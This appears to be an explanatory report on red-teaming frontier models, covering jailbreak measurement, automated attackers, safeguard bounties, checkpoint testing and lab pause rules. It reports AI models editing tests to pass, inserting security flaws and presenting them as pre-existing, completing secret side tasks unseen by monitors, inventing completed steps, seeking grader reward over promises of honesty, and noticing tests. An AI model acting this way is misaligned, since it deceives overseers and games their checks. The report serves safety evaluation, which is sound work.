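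False alarms inflate the measured attack success rate more as the attack budget grows, because every extra attempt gives the grader another chance to make one. If a model never fails but the grader wrongly flags 2.3% of attempts independently, the model would appear to fail at least once in 1 − 0.977^15 = 29% of 15-attempt attacks. A published success rate for attacks that allow many attempts is hard to trust unless the lab also publishes its grader's false alarm rate, or uses a program to check for something unambiguous like a deleted file.

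Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The attacks used 7,826 harmful requests, and Franco later added Fable 5.1 to the study. A quick grader scored each answer during the attack. Five models, each from a different company, then judged every apparent success again, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful.

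One method, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt after each refusal, produced many apparent successes against Opus 4.8, but only 15.5% of them survived the second judgement. Based on the published counts, Franco would have reported a success rate of about 49% without the panel, instead of 7.7%. The share that survived varied a lot between tests, reaching 93.8% for one method against Fable 5.1, so the initial grader's errors wouldn't have cancelled out in a comparison.

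A panel of judges still needs a rule for how many must agree. The table gives success rates for the two attack methods that Franco ran in full on all three models.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 (the published rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
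| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 under the two most lenient rules and considerably stronger under the two strictest, so anyone claiming that Opus 4.8 is safer needs to specify the rule. The rates fall sharply under the strictest rules mainly because one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20% of the apparent successes, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%.

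The panel saw only answers the first grader had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not recover missed jailbreaks. Franco also read a small sample by hand. About a fifth of the confirmed answers opened like refusals but then complied with hedging, so a grader that reads only the opening would misclassify them.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. FAR.AI's reviewers re-examined the 84 answers on which the grader and the human labels disagreed, without knowing either verdict, and agreed with the grader on 18 of them. Standards for partial success also differ. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, a September 2026 comparison of automated graders with human labels, counts partly successful attacks as successes in its yes-or-no scoring. FAR.AI rejects anything generic or hedged, so it would call some of those answers failures.

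### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Franco made almost 47,000 attempts on each of two models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using fixed disguises such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces. These attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A method that tries many versions of a prompt and refines the promising ones succeeded on 8.5% of the same requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5.

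Combining these results into one success rate would be misleading. Across all four methods Franco used on Opus 4.8, the rate was about 2.0%, because fixed disguises made up 70% of the attempts. Anyone can lower an overall success rate by adding attacks that don't work, so a lab should report the rate for each kind of attack separately.

Fixed attacks become less effective partly because developers patch the ones that circulate, so a good score on an old list may show only that the developer has seen those attacks. Because of this patching, FAR.AI rewrote public jailbreaks and kept only the underlying idea. NIST argues that security evaluations have to keep changing because real adversaries look for new attacks and tailor them to the target.

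OpenAI tries to limit this problem by taking half the prompts on its fixed list from a held-out attacker, whose attacks it didn't use for training. It reports a 91.5% refusal rate for Astra on the cyber prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. That interval accounts for chance in which prompts were sampled, but not for the possibility that future attackers will write different ones.

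OpenAI's adaptive test, which also uses held-out attackers, is stricter because Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt in a budget of n. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is (1 − p)^n, so even a robust model's score falls as the budget grows.

Adaptive tests make models harder to compare because each model faces different attacks. A low score can mean a weak model or a skilled attacker. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, and acknowledges that this may explain some of the increase in failure rate. Fixed attacks are better for checking whether last month's jailbreaks still fail, because only the target changes. There is no good substitute for adaptive attacks when estimating how a model would fare against a determined attacker.

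### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI looked for signs of this awareness when it reran tasks from its employees' coding work with new models. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed such signs in 8.83% of runs, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original coding work.

These runs measured how the models behaved on ordinary tasks, where a model that detects a possible test might avoid a shortcut it would otherwise take. Jailbreak tests should suffer less from this bias, because a model should refuse a suspicious request whether or not it is part of a test. The bias can also go the other way, because a model that treats a scenario as unreal may be more likely to comply. In Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, telling agents that they were inside a simulation helped get them to do harmful things.

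One check is to leave out the tasks on which any model mentioned a test. When OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the Astra family, the model had about 37% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 36% fewer on all tasks. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from runs in which a model wrote that it had noticed the test.

The check works only if models write down what they notice, and newer models have more control over what they write. OpenAI asked models to follow odd instructions about their private reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. With reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The absence of suspicion in Astra's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that it didn't notice a test than it would be for older models. Making test tasks look like real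 work and removing labels that give them away is more dependable than searching the reasoning afterwards.

### Why scores rarely compare

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol alone range from terrible to perfect.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed jailbreaks, high-risk biology | 94.2% of attacks succeeded |
| OpenAI's fixed jailbreaks, cyber | 41.0% succeeded |
| Gray Swan's prompt injections | 27.0% succeeded within 15 attempts |
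| OpenAI's automated indirect prompt injections | 3.77% succeeded per attempt |
| FAR.AI's combined jailbreaks, five domains | None of 1,500 was universal |

The two biology results don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests. OpenAI attacked the bare model with prompts that attacking models had written to beat its earlier models, and counted every harmful answer. FAR.AI attacked the system that customers use, with its outer safeguards in place, and counted only universal jailbreaks. If the two figures had come from rival companies' reports, comparing them would lead to an absurd conclusion about which model was safer.

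Even scores from the same lab aren't always comparable. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores in its Astra card with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test sets have changed. To compare models, it reruns older models on the current tests.

The failure rate can also depend on whether empty replies, which can't contain anything harmful, are counted. In Franco's main comparison, Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to only 56% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 gave one to 91%. Under the method that explores many versions of a prompt, Fable 5 failed on 5.0% of all attempts and Opus 4.8 on 8.5%. Among the attempts that drew a non-empty reply, the rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. A customer should use the rate over all attempts, since a blocked request does no harm. The rate among replies is more useful to a developer who wants to know what happens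 once an attacker gets a reply.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* proposes a common measure called the "resilience gap", which is how far a system's share of acceptable answers falls when public jailbreaks are used. The same graders score the answers with and without jailbreaks, so a change of graders can't cause the gap, but an unsafe system can still have a small one. Suppose one system gives acceptable answers to 99% of harmful requests normally and 80% under attack, while another manages only 60% and 55%. The gaps are 19 and 5 percentage points, so the second system looks more resilient, even though it gives unacceptable answers to 40% of harmful requests without any jailbreak.

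## Testing checkpoints while the model is still training

A frontier model changes throughout training, so an attack success rate describes only the checkpoint that testers attacked. Labs test unfinished models anyway, because faults can get harder to remove as training continues and staff use the model before the public does.

### Why labs don't wait for the finished model

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might learn that it can pass a coding exercise by editing the tests. If testers notice at the second checkpoint, the developer can repair the exercise and resume from the first. By the twentieth, the model has had far more practice at cheating, and the developer has to either discard most of the run or try to train the habit out.

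Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, shows how finding problems early can help a lab improve a model. The system card reports a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. Automated monitoring also found that when staff asked earlier versions to find security flaws, the models very occasionally inserted a flaw into a sandboxed copy of the software and presented it as if it had already been there. Anthropic adjusted the training several times with such behaviour in mind and believes that the final model is much better, though not free of the problem.

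### How o3 changed during one training run

The best public experiment on how behaviour changes between checkpoints comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested several checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all from one reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

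Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether the model was reward-seeking, meaning that it did what it believed the grader would reward. This is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically when the grader rewards what the developer intended. So they changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

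gap = share of programs with comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't − share when users prefer them and the grader doesn't.

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues usually converted the shares to log-odds before subtracting, so that changes would still show up in behaviors that started out very rare or very common.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe it or might realise it was being tested. The documents also had to describe two parties who wanted different things, because in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models assumed that the others agreed. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would too, and started using them.

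To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy was trained to please.

Across 14 coding tests, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had just learned the documents better.

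Højmark and colleagues then tested a preference with moral weight. The model had explicitly promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

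| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's belief that the grader rewards finishing increased the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one.

These figures don't measure how often o3 lies in ordinary use. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its original level, probably because so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. This test also compared only two checkpoints, and the strength of the trend varied across the coding tests. The released o3 had safety training that these checkpoints lacked. Still, the experiment is good evidence that training for ability alone can make a model more attentive to its grader. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect.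 A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

A checkpoint may therefore pass a safety test because it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues argue that if the developer then trains against each failure the red teamers find, the model may learn only what graders reward in those settings. Its behaviour in other settings could stay the same.

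### Which checkpoints to test

A lab can schedule tests by how much computing it has used. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post on the first version of OpenAI's safety policy, the company planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra hardware. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, aimed for a round of tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. A 64-fold increase in effective compute would trigger at least six rounds of testing under OpenAI's plan and two under Google DeepMind's.

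METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared AI companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they typically call for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards are inadequate.

Compute is a reasonable guide to when new abilities might appear, but a poor guide to changes in behaviour during reinforcement learning, where a small mistake in the reward can have a large effect with little compute. A testing schedule therefore needs triggers for extra tests, such as a change to the grader or the training exercises, an unexplained jump in reward, or a plan to give the model new tools. OpenAI reacted to such a trigger on August 7, 2026, when it determined that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's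 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, including outside training and evaluation.

Cost limits how thoroughly a lab can test each checkpoint. Anthropic's 2022 crowd workers cost at least $15 per attack, so 500 human attacks on each of 30 checkpoints would cost at least $225,000 at that rate. A lab can instead run a cheap automated suite on every checkpoint and use human testers on only a few, such as the first one that follows instructions reliably and the one that staff are about to use. The suite should include attacks that worked before, new ones from an attacking model, and harmless requests that look suspicious. The lab has to keep the suite's settings fixed so that it can tell whether a change in results comes from the model or the test.

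When a late checkpoint fails a test, the earlier checkpoints also help the team find the cause. Suppose the first of 33 checkpoints resists an attack and the last doesn't. Testing the middle one halves the stretch of training in which the weakness could have appeared, and five such tests narrow it to the interval between two neighbouring checkpoints. The team can then look at what changed in that interval. This works only if the weakness persisted once it appeared.

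For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) says it generally judges dangerous capabilities from both the release candidates and trends during training. But the card's results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified, so readers mostly can't see those trends. Outside evaluators may receive a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

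### Telling a real change from noise

Suppose 12 of 500 attacks succeed against one checkpoint and 25 of 500 against a later one. The failure rate has gone from 2.4% to 5.0%, a rise of 2.6 percentage points. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.024 × 0.976 / 500 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.0119, or 1.19 points,

and the 95% interval is 2.6 ± 1.96 × 1.19, or roughly 0.3 to 4.9 points. The interval excludes zero, so on its own this looks like a real deterioration, though the size of it is very uncertain.

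The trouble is that nobody makes only one comparison. With ten independent comparisons and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one interval will exclude zero is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

A lab that tracks 50 kinds of failure over ten successive comparisons should expect around 25 false alarms in total, about half of which would look like improvements.

One common correction for ten comparisons divides the permitted error rate by ten. The interval in the example then widens to between −0.7 and 5.9 points, which includes zero, so the rise no longer counts as established. But applying that rule to every result would miss real problems, and missing a problem is usually worse than running a second test. It makes more sense to rerun the comparison with new attacks whenever the ordinary interval excludes zero. With 2,000 attacks on each checkpoint and the same failure rates, the interval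 would shrink to between 1.4 and 3.8 points.

Keeping the result of each attack also helps, because it can give stronger evidence of a change than the totals alone. If the team used the same 500 attacks both times, and the later checkpoint failed on the original 12 plus 13 others, all 13 changes were for the worse. That would happen about once in 8,000 times if changes in either direction were equally likely.

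### Turning attacks into training data

The obvious response to a successful attack is to train the model on it, but the model may then learn to recognise that wording and nothing else. A sensible procedure has four steps:

1. Have a person confirm that each attack really worked.
2. Group the attacks by the trick they use. Set aside some groups entirely, along with a few attacks from each of the others.
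3. Have a model write variations on the remaining attacks, and add harmless requests that resemble them.
4. Train on good answers to both kinds of request, then test on everything, including what was set aside.

The table shows two invented outcomes after such a round of training.

| Test | Before | After, if the model memorised | After, if it learned more broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks used in training that succeed | 60% | 1% | 3% |
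| Reworded versions that succeed | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| Attacks using other tricks that succeed | 55% | 53% | 24% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused | 4% | 5% | 5% |

A lab that looked only at the first row would choose the worse model. Wallace and colleagues held back some of GPT-Red's attacks from GPT-5.6's training to avoid this kind of mistake. Rerunning old attacks is still useful as a regression test, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the company did this for Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. The last row helps detect a model that has become safer by refusing more.

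Sometimes it is better to fix the training itself. If a model cheats because an exercise rewards cheating, that reward will work against any examples of honest work added to the training. OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026 therefore call for AI agents that look for flawed exercises and fix them.

Repeated testing can also make the results less informative, even if no test prompt ever enters the training data. *nostalgebraist's shortform*, a blogger's critique of an Anthropic system card, describes the company running the same evaluations on many snapshots and using the results to guide training. The blogger suspects that the company keeps going until the model passes enough of the tests. If so, the released model is bound to pass, and passing is no longer much evidence that it is aligned.

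Chance alone can produce part of this effect. If 20 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 4% and a lab tests each with 500 attacks, the best result will typically be about 12 failures. The lab that picks that checkpoint will report a failure rate of 2.4%. Testing the chosen checkpoint again with new attacks corrects that error.

It doesn't correct for months of adjustments that the developer kept because they improved the score. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to address this by keeping its tests separate from its training. Apart from its review of behaviour during training, none of its alignment assessments used the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as training, and many covered behaviour that training hadn't directly targeted. This makes memorisation unlikely, but results from those tests could still have influenced which version the company kept. A lab could deal with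 that by holding back one set of tests until it has a release candidate.

### The check before staff get the model

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it first limited use to a small group for 24 hours, so nobody else could run the model as an agent on company systems. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel.

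In one test, researchers replayed a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents and examined what the new model did. In another, they altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. Security specialists also tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys. It refused under pressure, and once revealed a malicious system prompt to the user instead of obeying it.

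In the tests, the snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes invented steps that it claimed to have completed. But the team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use by staff. Anthropic concedes that the tests didn't put the model under enough pressure in long agentic sessions, which are hard to imitate with its automated auditor. Some of the behaviour was also very rare. Monitoring later found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing one attempt. They would need at least 1.5 million for the same chance of seeing clearly dishonest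 behaviour, which occurred in fewer than 0.0002% of completions.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new evaluations. By September, it also required an alignment evaluation before staff could use Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, makes alignment testing and close monitoring part of the company's internal deployment stage, between research and public release.

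Both companies learned things from staff use that their tests had missed, so a check like this is best treated as a filter for blatant failures. Access should then widen gradually. As Anthropic also noticed, a small group of users limits the damage but exposes the model to fewer of the situations in which something might go wrong. Anthropic plans to repeat the check for future models, after rehearsing it on an even earlier snapshot to sort out technical problems.

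### Who can stop the run

A failed test achieves little if the people who see the result can't act on it. In September 2026, OpenAI set out guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI describes that level of rigour as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

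*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the safety review for a training run. The team responsible for the run writes a safety case explaining how it trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. A colleague who did not help write the case then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each can veto the run.

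One sceptical reviewer can therefore stop a run that the others favour. But all of the reviewers work for the company that wants the model, so they may be reluctant to use their veto. The guidelines are meant to counter this by giving auditors access to the evidence and by counting safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

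A review before the run can't respond to problems that arise during it. OpenAI's monitoring system starts with probes that run at every token, or piece of text, the model produces. Anything suspicious goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Under the rule OpenAI announced in August, those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers.

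This rule rightly places the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But thirty minutes is a long time for a fast agent, and the August version depended on people to trigger a pause. The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. By November, OpenAI was training models without an internet connection, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, and the company can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

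OpenAI disclosed in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained and tested smaller models to gather more evidence of alignment.

### Results that don't carry over

Evidence from a smaller run or an earlier checkpoint may not apply to the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Labs should therefore rely on a clean early result only until a set point, such as the next change to the reward or the next increase in compute.

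Poor early results can mislead too. Anthropic compared an early version of Mythos Preview with competitors' models on a public test suite, and expected that version to be less robust than the one it eventually deployed. The early score therefore probably understated the final model's robustness. Early tests of dangerous capabilities tend to understate the risk instead, because an unfinished model may perform too poorly to reveal its capabilities. Under its first framework, OpenAI dealt with this by fine-tuning models specifically for dangerous tasks before testing them.

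A model's awareness of tests can also change between checkpoints. Anthropic used a new method to examine Mythos Preview's internal activity and found that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, so it couldn't tell whether the share was rising. If a later checkpoint behaves better but also suspects a test more often, part of the improvement may not be real. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking test awareness during training.

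### When the test itself is dangerous

Testers often remove a checkpoint's safeguards to see what it can do, and they may also give it tools and a realistic target. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company had reduced its models' safeguards for the 2026 cybersecurity evaluations in which the models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Labs therefore need to red team the containment around a test as much as the model itself. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model, and has designed its network so that one compromised job can't by itself give a model access to the internet. It is also building automated attackers to test these boundaries continuously. In August, many Astra training and evaluation jobs had not yet moved to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first so that stricter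 security wouldn't delay the tests it most needed.

Outsiders could also steal a checkpoint. A helpful-only checkpoint would be more useful to a criminal than the finished product, because it has no refusals to get past and a thief could run it without classifiers or account bans. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints. Labs can reduce the risk further by making few helpful-only copies and deleting them after testing, although once a copy is deleted they can't rerun an old test on the same model.

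## Testing the release candidate

When training ends, the lab picks a release candidate, often with a launch date in mind. In the weeks before launch, it reruns old attacks, searches for new ones, lets outside testers attack the model, fixes the weaknesses they find, and tests again. OpenAI documented most of these steps for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026.

### Fixing the version to test

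A test result applies to one configuration, meaning a particular copy of the model with particular instructions, classifier settings and tools. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office applications, with ambiguous instructions and many chances to do damage, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused them in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI added its confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore about 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and about 2.7 times with it. The second comparison is the relevant one for users because they get the policy by default.

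Instructions made an even bigger difference when Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately in 58% of them through the API without instructions, and in 96% with the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website. A business that builds a product on the API has to write its own instructions.

External testers usually have to start before the developer has finished the model. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra. SecureBio had a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. A lab should record exactly which versions each tester had and repeat a sample of the tests on the version it launches, because a late change to a classifier could invalidate a result that the launch decision depends on.

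### Known attacks

OpenAI ran its fixed list of jailbreaks on the bare model, without classifiers. The table shows the share of attacks that each model refused and includes two cheaper models that followed Astra later in September.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
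| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Two days before the launch, OpenAI announced only Astra's cyber result, 91.5% compared with 59%. This is Astra's lowest score and its smallest improvement, and cyber is the area where OpenAI considers the model most dangerous.

The attackers aimed these prompts at earlier models, so the results exaggerate the gains. Half the prompts came from a held-out attacker. The published rates combine the two halves, but even if all of Astra's cyber failures fell in the held-out half, it would still have refused 83% of those prompts. Memorised attacks therefore can't account for most of its score.

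Luna refused more cyberattack requests than GPT-6 Sol but did worse in every other row. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra gave safe answers to 99.8% of severe requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%.

OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and systematic variations on them, against the full system. It found no material regressions. None of the cyber jailbreaks produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known browser flaws on which Astra scores 100% without obstruction.

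This is a stricter standard than checking whether the model starts to answer. A jailbreak can get past the refusals and still leave the model doing poor work, for example because disguising the request makes the task harder to follow. OpenAI therefore checks how much of its ability the model keeps. But ExploitBench covers only advanced exploits. An old jailbreak that fails there might still work for something easier, such as ransomware, so the result doesn't support a claim about cybercrime in general.

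### New attacks

OpenAI next ran an adaptive test to look for attacks that nobody had tried. Held-out attackers tried to break Astra over several turns. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those it had used in training. Astra and GPT-6 Sol resisted them better than earlier models did.

When testing the full system, OpenAI's red teamers could read two things that customers can't: Astra's private reasoning and the internal policies that specify what the safeguards should block. With this access, the automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and continued to attack them, but it didn't publish how many jailbreaks it found or how well the mitigations worked.

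OpenAI's partial figure of 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra equals one GPU running for nearly 23 years. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks in its previous family of models, according to their system card, *GPT-5.6*. Astra wasn't necessarily tested less, because its figure is incomplete and OpenAI says its newer attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing.

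To test Fable 5, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker could take up to 400 turns on a task, break it into small pieces, and rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 73% for Opus 4.7 and 57% for Opus 4.8 with their usual safeguards.

Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. These tasks were well within Fable 5's ability, so when it failed one, the cause was almost always the safeguards rather than a lack of hacking skill. Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a serious weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

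### The 1,000 hours on Fable 5

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The system card makes this claim look weaker because it describes a public bounty that tested Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. Anthropic ran the bounty with Gray Swan and estimated that the roughly 100,000 attempts it received represented on the order of 1,000 hours of work.

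The classifier was the same for Opus and Fable 5. The probe, which reads a model's internal activity, had to be trained separately for Opus, though on the same data. Testing safeguards on an older model is a sensible way to start early, and the result is good evidence about the classifier. It is weaker evidence about the probe, and it doesn't show how Fable 5 would respond to an attack that got past the safeguards.

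A separate private bounty for jailbreaking Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. If each submission took about 36 seconds, as long as an attempt in the public contest, participants spent only about 20 hours in total. They may have spent longer because people may take more care over a submission, but the total was probably far below 1,000 hours. Anthropic acknowledges that its identity checks and the bounty's short duration limited the number of attempts.

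Contestants also worked without API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, as Anthropic's own automated attacker could. The bounty therefore tested the safeguards against people with roughly the same access as a customer of the chat product, plus some extra tools.

Other testers worked alongside the bounties.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
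|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable-style classifiers | About 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | Uneven blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
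| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five on another technique | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | The final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions; partial success with agents |

Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. Those five days are a rough measure of how long the changes delayed a skilled attacker who already had a working method.

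Within a few hours, the institute's red teamers could get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get an agent to take several malicious steps in a row, though they couldn't reliably complete a long task. The institute warns that it was adapting its methods to a new kind of test, so these times don't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models. But they do show that results depend heavily on who is attacking, since a large crowd had found only two narrow jailbreaks in a similar system.

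Anthropic's statement that there was "no universal jailbreak" was still accurate even though someone had got through the safeguards, because Anthropic reserves that term for methods that unblock most or all cyber tasks. Anthropic released the model while the institute was still working on it.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to respond quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. That standard is reasonable, but a test lasting two or three days can't confirm that the safeguards meet it. Fable 5 also needed the outer layers. Without them, the underlying model refused 90% of malicious requests made to a coding agent, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It later had to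 defend those safeguards in a recall.

### What outside testers found in Astra

Four private red-teaming firms attacked Astra's safeguards. They had worked on earlier OpenAI launches and knew the company's policies. OpenAI gave them a special API that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so they could look for a weak one. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

Those criteria were hard to meet. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid. For cyber attacks, testers then tried it on part of ExploitBench, and ran promising ones on the full benchmark to measure how much ability the model had lost. The finding that "none met the criteria" therefore doesn't rule out narrow or clumsy jailbreaks. OpenAI's own search had found jailbreaks that helped with exploit development. The results may differ because OpenAI's team had extra access, or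 because OpenAI made repairs before the firms began. The company hasn't published the hours or dates that would show which explanation is right.

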